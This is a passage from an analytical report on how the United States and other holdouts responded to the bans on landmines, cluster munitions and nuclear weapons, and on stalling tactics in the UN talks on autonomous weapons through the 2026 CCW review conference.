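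The United States has kept its rule against persistent mines through every change of policy since 2004, probably because the military no longer wanted them. The Department of Defense said in 2020 that it had none in its operational inventory. The CCW's revised mines protocol, which legally binds the United States, also restricts them. Presidents have repeatedly reversed one another's policies on self-destructing mines, which the Pentagon still values.

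### The one per cent standard

The Pentagon's limit of 1 per cent on submunitions that fail to explode predates the Oslo process. A 2001 policy applied it to all submunitions made from 2005 onward, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States Cluster Munition Ban Policy* (2020). In 2008, after a year-long review that began once the Oslo process was under way, Defense Secretary Robert Gates extended the limit from production to use. From 2019, American forces were not to use any cluster munition that exceeded it. Until then, a combatant commander had to approve any use of those that did.

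An attack with 155 American M26 rockets would scatter about 100,000 submunitions. If 1 per cent fail to explode, 1,000 duds are left on the ground, and if 5 per cent fail, 5,000 are. Some manufacturers claim failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent, but the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2022) reports that clearance specialists have often found rates of 10 to 30 per cent, which would leave 10,000 to 30,000 duds.

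Submunitions fail more often in the field than in tests, mostly because of how their fuzes work. Many arm themselves by spinning, then explode when they hit something hard. Mud can soften the impact, branches can catch a submunition before it lands, and one that lands at the wrong angle may not go off. Age, air temperature and the method of delivery also matter. A manufacturer that tests new munitions on firm, open ground will see few of these problems.

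How a government counts failures also matters. The 2008 policy limited the unexploded submunitions left on the battlefield. The reliability test in the 2017 policy covers only submunitions "properly dispensed" from their canister, so those in a canister that never opens don't count. If one canister in a hundred stays shut and 1 per cent of the other submunitions fail, the weapon passes the test but leaves almost 2 per cent of its submunitions unexploded. Congress's stricter test for exports requires a failure rate of 1 per cent or less "across the range of intended operational environments".

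### The deadline that the Pentagon dropped

The 2008 policy would have removed more than 99.9 per cent of the American stockpile. Only one weapon, the CBU-105 bomb, met its standard, and the manufacturer, Textron, stopped making it in 2016. On 30 November 2017, 13 months before the policy was due to take effect, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan let the armed forces keep their existing munitions until better ones replaced them, and set no deadline for replacement. New purchases had to meet the one per cent test, have electronic safeguards that disable duds within 15 minutes, or fall outside the Convention on Cluster Munitions' ban.

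The Congressional Research Service had described the 2008 limit as "unwaiverable". After Shanahan's decision, senior officials told Human Rights Watch that the deadline had been "an aspirational goal". Both descriptions were accurate in a sense, because no commander could waive the limit but a later Pentagon leader could cancel it.

Ryan Boone, an analyst quoted in the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions*, defended the change as a stopgap that avoided a "self-imposed capability gap". He was right that the gap would have been large, but the Pentagon had set the deadline itself and had nine years to develop replacements.

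The policy did affect what the army bought. In 2018 it ordered Swedish shells that the cluster munitions treaty allows, to fill the gap left by its older shells. By March 2020 the order had grown to 3,379 shells for $245 million, or about $72,500 each.

Dropping the deadline also weakens the argument that the 2011 CCW protocol would have added little to existing Pentagon policy, because a deputy secretary could not have used a memo to end US obligations under a ratified protocol.

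### What the policies bound in Ukraine

Since 2009, Congress has included the export limit in the Pentagon's annual budget. Biden nevertheless approved at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, without disclosing the quantities, according to Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026). Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, put the shells' failure rate at 2.35 per cent, according to press coverage reposted in WNU Editor's *Congressional Report Says U.S. Cluster Bombs Are Failing* (2023). Even at that rate, they failed more than twice as often as the limit allowed. Biden bypassed the limit using the Foreign Assistance Act, which lets a president declare such aid "vital to the security interests of the United States" and notify Congress.

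Although the export limit was a law and not just a Pentagon policy, a president could bypass it simply by issuing a declaration. The 2011 protocol had no such exception, and it prohibited transferring most munitions that lacked a safeguard and exceeded the one per cent rate. The protocol would probably have barred many of these transfers if the United States had ratified it.

In November 2024 Biden also approved sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, a member of the Mine Ban Treaty. His 2022 policy ruled out exporting mines or helping anyone outside Korea to break the treaty. White House officials said the policy remained in place. The administration called the transfer a "limited exception", according to Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, and announced a second transfer twelve days later.

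Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, argued that Ukraine needed the mines to stop Russian infantry advancing on foot ahead of their vehicles, and added that Ukraine was already making its own. The American mines may have reduced the danger to civilians if they replaced Ukrainian ones that stay active for longer. One of the types sent is supposed to destroy itself within 4 or 48 hours, but Landmine Monitor reports that some fail to do so and that clearance teams must treat even deactivated mines as live.

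The Mine Ban Treaty did not stop Ukraine, a member, from accepting American antipersonnel mines or from making and using others. In July 2025, Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty during the war, but the other members formally rejected the suspension and affirmed that Ukraine remained bound. No other government had a similar right to object when Biden made an exception to his own policy by sending Ukraine the mines.

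Trump may go further on cluster munitions. The State Department is prepared to authorise a planned Turkish sale to Ukraine that would include more than 10 million submunitions, most of them in shells that American forces retired in 1994. The submunitions would leave about 100,000 duds at a 1 per cent failure rate and about a million at 10 per cent. Human Rights Watch says it is not publicly known whether Trump has made the declaration that Biden used.

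### How much the policies changed

The best argument for these policies is that the alternative was often no rule at all. A president who can't find 67 votes in the Senate for a treaty can still sign a policy. The American record is also fairly good for a country outside the treaties. The United States has acknowledged only one use of antipersonnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. It exported none between 1992 and the transfers to Ukraine, has made none since 1997, and has spent more than a billion dollars looking for alternatives to them. Its only known use of cluster munitions since the 2003 invasion of Iraq was one strike in Yemen in 2009, though The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) mentions unverified allegations that it used them in Iran in 2026.

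Landmine Monitor's 2026 report finds that three other holdouts, India, Russia and South Korea, appear to be producing or developing antipersonnel mines, according to Human Rights Watch. Mines Action Canada reports evidence of new cluster munition production in those three countries and in China. China, Russia and South Korea have said they can't afford to replace all their submunitions with more reliable types, so the one per cent standard may be realistic only for a rich army.

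But American policies don't explain much of American restraint. The United States had almost stopped using antipersonnel mines five years before Clinton's policy, and cluster munitions five years before Gates's. Congress's auditors found that commanders in the 1991 Gulf War were reluctant to use mines because the mines got in the way of their own troops and could kill them. Stigma may have mattered as well. Although official American policy calls cluster munitions legitimate, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, condemned Iran in March 2026 for using them, calling them an "inherently indiscriminate type of munition", as Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026) reports.

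The promised deadlines were a particular weakness because all three (2006, 2010 and 2018) fell after the president who set them had left office. Only the 2010 deadline seems to have been met, and it applied to mines the military was already giving up. Since 2014, every change of party in the White House has eventually reversed the rule on self-destructing mines. Members can also leave a treaty, as five European countries have recently done with the landmine ban, but they must give public notice and wait for the withdrawal to take effect.

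A revocable policy can still do lasting good if the government destroys weapons while the policy is in force. The Clinton administration had destroyed 1.5 million mines by September 1997, but most later policies restricted use and left the weapons in storage. Production can also resume after it stops. Israel said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer of cluster weapons had stopped making them, but in February 2026 the press reported that the Pentagon had agreed to buy at least $210 million worth of new cluster shells from an Israeli state-owned company.

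## How far the bans held without the major powers

A holdout keeps its legal right to use a weapon by staying out of the ban. It needs a counter-strategy only if it wants something more, such as allies who stay out too, or less embarrassment when it uses the weapon. A counter-strategy can therefore affect who joins, the treaty's terms, what members do and what holdouts do, and it can succeed on one of these measures and fail on another. For example, the cluster munitions treaty's clause on joint operations gave the United States much of what it wanted in the text but also made it easier for American allies to join.

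| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions | Nuclear ban treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joined | 162 parties, after five withdrawals | 112 parties, after one withdrawal | 75 parties, no withdrawals |
| What the text says | No exception for Korea or antitank systems | Nearly all types banned; joint operations allowed | No exceptions; threats and stationing also banned |
| What members do | Over 55 million mines destroyed; Ukraine uses and makes mines | 179 million submunitions destroyed; no confirmed use | No member had warheads when it joined |
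| What holdouts do | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia use mines; 15 states make them or keep the option | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine use them; 18 states make them or keep the option | Arsenals are growing |

The landmine figures come from Human Rights Watch and the cluster munitions figures mostly from Handicap International, both summarising the 2026 Monitor reports. Kyrgyzstan signed the nuclear treaty in September 2025, bringing the number of states that had signed or joined it to 99, a majority of the world's countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025). But Norwegian People's Aid's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) shows that this majority has not restrained the nuclear-armed states.

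### What members did

The landmine and cluster munitions bans have had their best results among their own members. Of the 162 parties to the Mine Ban Treaty, 157 report that they have no stockpiled mines. Greece and Ukraine still hold stocks they should have destroyed by 2008 and 2010, respectively. Thirty-two parties have cleared all the mined land they knew of, most recently Croatia in March 2026. Under the cluster munitions treaty, 42 states have destroyed all the stocks they declared, and only six keep live munitions for research and training. Germany keeps the most, with 50.

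The clean record on cluster munitions is probably due partly to which states joined the treaty. States that expected to need the weapons in a war tended to stay out, and no member has yet fought for its survival against a stronger army. The Mine Ban Treaty has such a member, Ukraine, which broke the treaty's rules. Thailand belongs to the landmine treaty but not the cluster munitions treaty. In its 2025 border conflict with Cambodia, it fired cluster munitions and accused Cambodia of laying banned mines, which Cambodia denied. Thailand's conduct is consistent with the view that membership matters, but a single conflict is weak evidence.

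Casualty figures are a poor guide to whether members of the Mine Ban Treaty comply. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, about 10 per cent more than in 2024 and the most since 2020. Just over half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty. Armed groups also improvise mines, and these caused more casualties than any other type in 2024, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025).

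Production seems to be increasing outside the treaties. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) found evidence of new cluster munition production in four countries, and a year later the number was nine. Some of this increase may reflect better information. For instance, researchers added Ukraine to the longer list of 18 producers only because they re-examined evidence of a missile test in 2019.

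### Six withdrawals

Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025, the first state to do so. Twelve days later, the defence ministers of Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty as well. They said military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased", and that their forces needed "freedom of choice" over weapons. Worry about Russia presumably prompted Lithuania's earlier exit too.

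Finland announced on 1 April that it would follow. Its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for changes in its security. The three Baltic states gave the required six months' notice on 27 June 2025 and left on 27 December. Finland left on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

Military leaders in Latvia, Estonia and Finland had recently seen no need to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) quotes the commander of Latvia's armed forces, Leonīds Kalniņš, as saying in January 2024 that there were far more efficient and modern weapons than landmines. He added that mines did little against mechanised infantry and that guarding minefields around the clock would take many soldiers. Estonia's commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that his forces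 could defend the country without leaving the treaty. Finland's armed forces had written in 2022 that they did not regard antipersonnel mines as a critical capability.

The governments may have wanted to reassure voters and warn Moscow more than they wanted the mines themselves, but some are now buying far more than those aims would require. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, roughly a quarter as many as all the treaty's members have destroyed. Polish officials have also raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies, and Finland plans to start making a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

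At least 22 members of the treaty expressed deep concern about the landmine withdrawals, as did the UN Secretary-General, the Red Cross and the African states as a group. Austria said it hoped the five departing states would still promise never to use, make or transfer mines. The campaign delivered a petition with more than 80,000 signatures. Even so, the campaign calls the public reaction of the treaty's other members "relatively muted", and its list of the 22 supports that, since it includes only seven of the 26 NATO allies that stayed in the treaty. The other allies had little wish to quarrel with neighbours who felt threatened by Russia, so the five faced few diplomatic consequences for leaving.

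### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine couldn't leave in the same way, because a member at war remains bound until the war ends. Instead, on 18 July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation, citing Russia's extensive use of mines. The legal argument, set out in a draft Ukrainian law, was that Ukraine had joined the treaty relying on a 1994 memorandum in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. On this argument, Russia's invasion was a "fundamental change of circumstances", which can justify suspension under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

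The campaign overstates Article 73 of the Vienna Convention when it answers that the article rules this argument out during armed conflict. The article says only that the convention does not prejudge how an outbreak of hostilities affects a treaty. The terms of the Mine Ban Treaty are a better answer. It forbids mines "under any circumstances", allows no reservations and blocks withdrawal in wartime, so its drafters had clearly thought about war. If invasion released a member, the treaty would bind only states that had no pressing reason to lay mines. Several governments filed objections with the UN, and the members later jointly rejected the suspension.

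In April 2025 Ukraine's official report under the Mine Ban Treaty stated in capital letters that the country did not produce antipersonnel mines. By then a Ukrainian group had been raising money on social media for parts to make 10,000 of them with 3D printers. The mines were to be dropped from drones, and the group said they had no self-destruct mechanism. Ukraine has since acquired, produced and used newly assembled mines, according to Human Rights Watch.

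### Russia's war or the holdouts' diplomacy?

Russia's war explains these losses much better than any counter-strategy does. All five states that left the landmine treaty are on or near Russia's border and cited the regional threat, and no member elsewhere has left. Russia is a holdout, and its conduct has damaged the ban more than American diplomacy has, though laying mines is not in itself a counter-strategy.

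The threat from Russia can't be the whole explanation, though. Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the treaty and joined the 22 critics. Lebanon became a member during a conflict. Governments facing danger still had a choice, and American behaviour may have influenced it.

The timing gives that idea only weak support. Biden announced the first transfer of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine on 20 November 2024, and Merilo still saw no need to leave the treaty about a month later. Trump's looser landmine policy came in December 2025, after all five governments had given notice of withdrawal. The four defence ministers made their recommendation two months into Trump's second term, when doubts about American protection were growing, but those doubts were about the alliance, not the ban. These accounts give no sign that Washington asked anyone to withdraw.

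American absence from the treaty may still have made it easier for other countries to leave. A government thinking of leaving knew that NATO's leading member would not object, and that it would join the United States outside the treaty rather than only Russia and China. This explanation is plausible but hard to test. It would also apply if the United States had simply refused to sign in 1997 and done nothing else to oppose the ban.

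### Does stigma restrain the holdouts?

Supporters of the bans argue that stigma leads even governments outside a treaty to use, make and sell less of the weapon. If that is right, a ban can work without the major powers, and membership figures understate its effect.

More than 50 states once made antipersonnel mines, and as many as 40 had stopped by 2025. Of those 40, 36 were members of the treaty banning the mines, which required them to stop. Only Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States had stopped without joining. Trade in cluster munitions also seems to have narrowed. At least 15 countries once supplied more than 50 types to at least 60 others, whereas the confirmed suppliers in the war in Ukraine have been the United States and North Korea.

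Only four of the about 35 governments outside the treaty are now confirmed users of antipersonnel mines. This is limited evidence that the ban restrains them, because most of the others, such as Singapore and Micronesia, are not fighting anyone. Myanmar, which is fighting, has laid mines every year since the Monitor's first report in 1999.

Armed groups provide better evidence. They cannot join the Mine Ban Treaty, yet at least 70 have promised since 1997 not to use antipersonnel mines. Such promises can be hard to check, and no group has made a new one since the start of 2024.

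Votes at the United Nations also show support for the bans, but voting for a resolution commits a state to little. The General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting the Mine Ban Treaty passed by 142 votes to none in 1997 and 173 to 1 in 2024. More than a dozen countries joined the treaty after repeatedly voting for the resolution, but the five states that have now left the treaty had voted for it too. The holdouts have also become more willing to vote against such resolutions. For a quarter of a century none of them opposed the landmine resolution, but Russia did in 2024. In December 2025 the United States voted against the equivalent resolution on cluster munitions for the first time, joined only by Russia.

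The rival explanation is that armies were losing interest in these weapons anyway. Kalniņš's remarks support it, as does the reluctance of American commanders to use mines in the 1991 Gulf War. It fits less well with India, whose army began receiving 700,000 new mines of a domestic design in late 2021, or Russia, which has been developing a mine with a seismic sensor since at least 2015. South Korea plans to mass-produce artillery-delivered mines in 2030 or 2031. Unlike the United States, these countries have long land borders with adversaries, so mines have probably lost value for some armies but not for others.

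The ban may also have caused some of the loss of interest. Finland's armed forces said in 2022 that they had adapted their operations to existing agreements. An army that can't have mines buys other equipment and trains with it, and after ten years it can honestly report that it doesn't need mines. The Latvian and Estonian assessments may therefore be as much a result of the treaty as of mines becoming obsolete.

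### Telling stigma from obsolescence

The two explanations are hard to separate. An army might give up mines because of the stigma, or because they weren't useful enough to justify storing them and training with them, and an outsider would see the same thing either way. If a war then made mines much more useful, the army could bring them back even if stigma had been the reason it gave them up. The return of mines to eastern Europe therefore doesn't prove that stigma never worked.

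The explanations predict different behavior at values between 2 and 6, where an army would keep its mines if there were no stigma against them. The informative cases are therefore states under a moderate threat, and their internal documents would be the most useful evidence. If commanders asked for the weapon and ministers refused because of how it would look, stigma affected the decision, but it probably didn't if commanders simply stopped asking.

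A comparison with antivehicle mines, a similar weapon that no treaty bans, would also help show whether stigma restrains the major powers. The United States gave Ukraine antitank mines for some time before it sent any antipersonnel ones, as would be expected if stigma discouraged the transfer. But if the Pentagon was right that Russian infantry had started advancing on foot, the need for antipersonnel mines was new, which could also explain the delay.

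The United States began a moratorium on exporting antipersonnel mines in October 1992, five years before the treaty and in the same month that six organisations founded the campaign for a ban. So neither the treaty nor the campaign can have done much to cause the moratorium, although humanitarian concern about mines was already growing.

The best test will come if the threat from Russia recedes. The five governments would then own millions of mines that they had already paid for and could keep at little cost. If they destroyed the mines and rejoined the treaty anyway, that would be strong evidence of stigma. Obsolescence would look like the better explanation if they left the mines to age in warehouses.

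## Delay and dilution in the talks on autonomous weapons

All three bans grew out of blocked talks, so a state that wants to prevent a fourth has a reason not to object too bluntly. If the United States had agreed in 2006 to a few more years of expert meetings on cluster munitions, fewer states would probably have followed Norway into the Oslo process.

Stalling works best when a state that opposes a ban keeps the issue in a forum that decides by consensus and allows enough progress to discourage supporters from starting separate talks, but never a binding result. It can delay by asking for another round of talks or a later deadline, or dilute the text by removing content until it would require little of anyone. A plain veto, by contrast, gives supporters no reason to wait. Stalling also differs from proposing a rival instrument, which its sponsor wants governments to adopt.

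Outsiders can't easily tell stalling from honest negotiation, since honest negotiators also ask for more time and softer wording. The talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) are the best-documented case, but even there, little evidence exists about motives.

### Talks since 2013

The CCW's members first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013. Experts met informally in each of the next three years, and the 2016 review conference set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven nonbinding guiding principles.

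The United States has proposed similar voluntary measures throughout the talks. In its *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2014), it suggested that talks on how governments review new weapons could produce "a set of best practices", and said it could support more time for them. NDTV's *US Rejects "Killer Robots" Agreement; Proposes Code Of Conduct At UN* reported that an American official, Josh Dorosin, proposed a "non-binding code of conduct" in December 2021. Breaking Defense (2023) expected American diplomats to call for voluntary self-restraint again, a week after 33 countries of the Americas had asked for a binding treaty.

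This consistency suggests that Washington believes what it says. It has argued that autonomous weapons could be more precise, and it would probably oppose a treaty even if nobody were threatening to negotiate one elsewhere. The offers came shortly before review conferences or with one in view, but governments decide on mandates at those conferences, so the timing is as consistent with an honest proposal as with an attempt to keep other states in the talks.

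The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing* reports that in 2021, for the first time, a majority of the CCW's 125 members wanted curbs. Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* similarly counts 68 supporters of a legal instrument. Russia, India and the United States doubted the need for a treaty, and that year's review conference produced only a vague promise to consider measures acceptable to all. A campaigner quoted in Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) expected countries such as New Zealand or Austria to start negotiations outside the United Nations.

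Austria instead took the subject to the UN General Assembly. These are the votes in the Assembly's disarmament committee:

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

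The 2026 figures come from The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, which lists China, Iran and Saudi Arabia among those abstaining.

Support for the UN resolutions hardly changed as the requests in them became more demanding. In 2023 governments asked the UN secretary-general to collect their views, in 2024 they arranged consultations in New York, and in 2026 they called for negotiations on rules. The United States joined the opponents only in 2025, when the resolutions were moving closer to a request it would have to refuse. But none of the votes opened negotiations, and they may have reduced the pressure to start them, because a government could vote yes every autumn without choosing between the CCW and a new forum.

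In 2023 the CCW gave its expert group a three-year mandate, the longest so far. The members asked for results "preferably before the end of 2025", according to a briefing in the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, but the group needed the full three years.

Russia was meanwhile disrupting meetings over procedure. In 2022 it deadlocked an expert session for two days. When the Brazilian chair moved the talks to an informal format, Russia also blocked live streaming, according to Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty. It restricted observers at the annual meetings of 2023 and 2024, both of which also became informal. By late 2025 the CCW was struggling to find a president for its next review conference, and the Eastern European states gave up their right to nominate one, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025) records.

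### The text of 4 September

The Dutch chair opened the expert group's last session in 2026 by describing its task, to formulate elements of an instrument, as "Nothing less, but also nothing more", according to a United Nations transcript (2026).

The group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revised between rounds. One version, GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), mentions self-destruct mechanisms and limits on where a weapon may operate. It also says that states "should" conduct legal reviews of new weapons and encourages them to share their practices voluntarily, bearing in mind national security and commercial restrictions.

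Some disputes were about single words. The yearbook of SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted in 2025 on keeping "lethal" in the description of the weapons, because the word was in the group's mandate and title. Most states wanted to delete it. If a rule covered only lethal systems, an army could argue that it didn't apply to a weapon designed to disable vehicles or injure people.

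Early in 2026 some participants complained that the draft omitted language on predictability, traceability and reliability that the group had previously agreed. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records their request to restore it. Predictability matters because a commander who can't foresee what a weapon will attack can't judge whether using it is lawful.

The group adopted its report by consensus on the session's last day, 4 September, and finished after midnight. Burkhalter's *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* reports that it had agreed on a definition and some basic principles. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down", but adds that a record number of states now supported negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block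 legal rules on AI weapons*, also says the report was diluted and blames Russia and the United States for gradually weakening the text, though he doesn't list what they removed. He works for Lex International, a philanthropic fund, and wants binding rules.

In 2025 a group of states including Switzerland and Uruguay called the rolling text "a sufficient basis to fulfil the mandate", while acknowledging it was still a work in progress (United Nations (2025)). If they were right, the final year of talks may have helped opponents more than supporters, because it gave opponents more time to remove parts of the text.

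### The review conference

Russia began raising procedural objections before the conference opened. On 12 and 13 November it held up two smaller CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". It also wanted to let any member end the observers' session by reporting a breach. Both meetings closed without adopting an agenda, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026).

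The main conference opened on 16 November with the same dispute. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that no other state backed the Russian demand. Russia could still block the agenda, however, and delegates spent much of the week in informal talks behind closed doors.

Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Løvold thinks Russia was targeting the European Union, an observer that had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion. The disruption of the two smaller meetings supports his explanation, because those meetings were not about autonomous weapons. Whatever the motive, closing the talks made it easier for any government to oppose a treaty, because campaigners and journalists could no longer hear who was objecting.

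Governments and outside bodies wanted very different timetables:

- The International Committee of the Red Cross asked for binding rules within a year, and about a dozen states supported a working paper proposing that deadline.
- A clear majority initially backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.
- The United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, which would have lasted until about the next review conference, in 2031.

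In KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), one delegate says of the American proposal, "They're just kicking the can down the road." Under the proposal, the CCW would have spent about 18 years on autonomous weapons without trying to write a binding rule.

The majority's proposal shrank over the last two days. Løvold's account allows a fairly exact reconstruction:

| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
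|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate | A binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Negotiate, or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mostly codifying existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
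| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument |

On Thursday Russia also demanded changes to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, which draws on news agency reports. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. The conference adopted the last version before dawn on Saturday, 21 November, and the experts are due to report in 2028.

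States therefore kept the deadline but dropped the promise of a treaty. Losing the verb "negotiate" may matter less than Løvold suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly, at Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty five years later. But that committee's mandate named a convention, whereas the CCW's new one names only an instrument. Losing "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" therefore looks more serious, because a set of optional guidelines would now fulfil the mandate.

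The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one by letting experts write the instrument itself, rather than only formulate its elements. That is enough progress to give a cautious government a reason to stay in the talks.

### Who weakened the mandate?

Accounts of American conduct differ. Løvold blames Russia and the United States together in his title, but in describing the final hours he attributes the last deletions to Russia alone. HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* reports that an anonymous diplomat told the news agency AFP late in the conference that only one delegation was "actively opposing" a process focused on negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, answered that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. Swissinfo, quoted by Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end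 with minimal consensus*, names the United States among the opponents of a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

These accounts are compatible if the two powers objected to different things. The United States opposed a binding result, and by 2:00 on Saturday the draft no longer provided for one. Washington could then accept the word "negotiate", but Russia still could not. On this reading, American resistance helps explain why the word "protocol" was dropped, and Russian resistance explains the later cuts. The United States may also have let Russia take the blame for an objection it partly shared, although Washington had openly criticised Russia's conditions on observers the week before.

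According to one report, the United States wanted negotiations to stretch over five years. NPR described a proposal that sounds less generous, with five years spent discussing guidelines. NPR's account is probably right, because it comes from reporting in Geneva and matches what the United States has proposed since 2014.

The European positions are also unclear. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), published on the first day, lists France and Germany among at least 50 states calling for a strict timetable to agree on binding rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, summarises later Politico reporting that France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts and Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

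France could fit both descriptions, since a hybrid would contain some binding rules. Germany is harder to place. It may have softened its position during the week, or the first count may have included governments that supported a deadline more firmly than a treaty. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey resisted binding rules along with the United States. Britain still disagreed with Russia on procedure, having objected to Russia's treatment of observers.

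Some of the dilution came from the treaty's supporters. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico.

### The case for staying

Supporters of the CCW can point out that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all attend. In August 2026 the United Nations and the Red Cross jointly said that the review conference "offers the clearest path available" to binding rules (PBS, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). The talks also build up agreed text. Turkey's delegate told the expert group in September that its elements would "provide a solid basis" for later work (United Nations). A major power that has accepted a definition of autonomous weapons by consensus will find it awkward to claim later that the term is undefined.

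An example with invented numbers shows when a coalition does better by staying in the talks than by leaving to agree its own ban. Suppose it values a binding protocol that includes the major powers at 10 and a ban without them at 6. Waiting two years lowers both values by 1.5, because more armies will have bought the weapons by then. A coalition that waits therefore gets 8.5 if the talks succeed, and 4.5 if they fail and it then agrees a ban without the major powers. Waiting is better than leaving at once if the chance of success is above 37.5 per cent.

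A stalling state can therefore keep the coalition waiting without conceding anything binding, as long as the coalition's estimate stays above that threshold. A small concession at the end of each mandate may be enough to keep it there. If the real chance is 10 per cent, waiting is worth only 4.9, which is 1.1 less than leaving now. If the weapons spread faster, so that two years of delay reduce the value of waiting by 3 instead of 1.5, the coalition should wait only if it thinks success is at least 75 per cent likely.

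A binding protocol by 2028 looks unlikely. The United States and Russia would have to accept in two years what they have resisted for more than a decade, and both have recently voted against resolutions that merely encourage progress. They could change their minds if an accident or a terrorist attack frightened them, or if cheap autonomous drones began to threaten their own forces. The war in Lebanon changed opinions about cluster munitions in a few months, but mostly among governments that later joined the ban.

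### The case for leaving

States can also keep some of the benefits of staying in the CCW without waiting for it to act. They can negotiate elsewhere without leaving, as Canada and Norway did, and take the agreed text with them. In *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* (2025), Article 36 valued the draft as a "crucial basis for effective negotiations on a treaty" with a broad range of members, and that treaty would not have to be a CCW protocol.

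A ban on autonomous weapons without the major powers might have more practical effect than the nuclear ban treaty has had. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even build. Many potential members could make or import them, so the ban would limit what they do. But states that feel threatened by Russia will be reluctant to give up a cheap weapon that Russia may use against them. The five European governments that left the Mine Ban Treaty for that reason are unlikely to sign early.

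Before the conference, even many campaigners wanted to try the CCW once more. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol there, while complaining that some states had been "weaponizing" consensus. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace group, was more pessimistic, writing in *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* that the forum had "likely exhausted its usefulness". The alternatives it listed were a new forum inside or outside the United Nations, or a patchwork of voluntary pledges.

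A General Assembly mandate would follow the route of the nuclear ban. The Assembly would call a negotiating conference that was open to every state and could decide by vote, so the major powers could not block the result or claim they had been excluded. The 163 votes of October 2026 are far more than such a mandate needs, but some of those governments want the negotiations held in the CCW and would probably not support a resolution that named a different forum. Opponents could also attend and dilute the text, or boycott the conference together, as most NATO members did in 2017.

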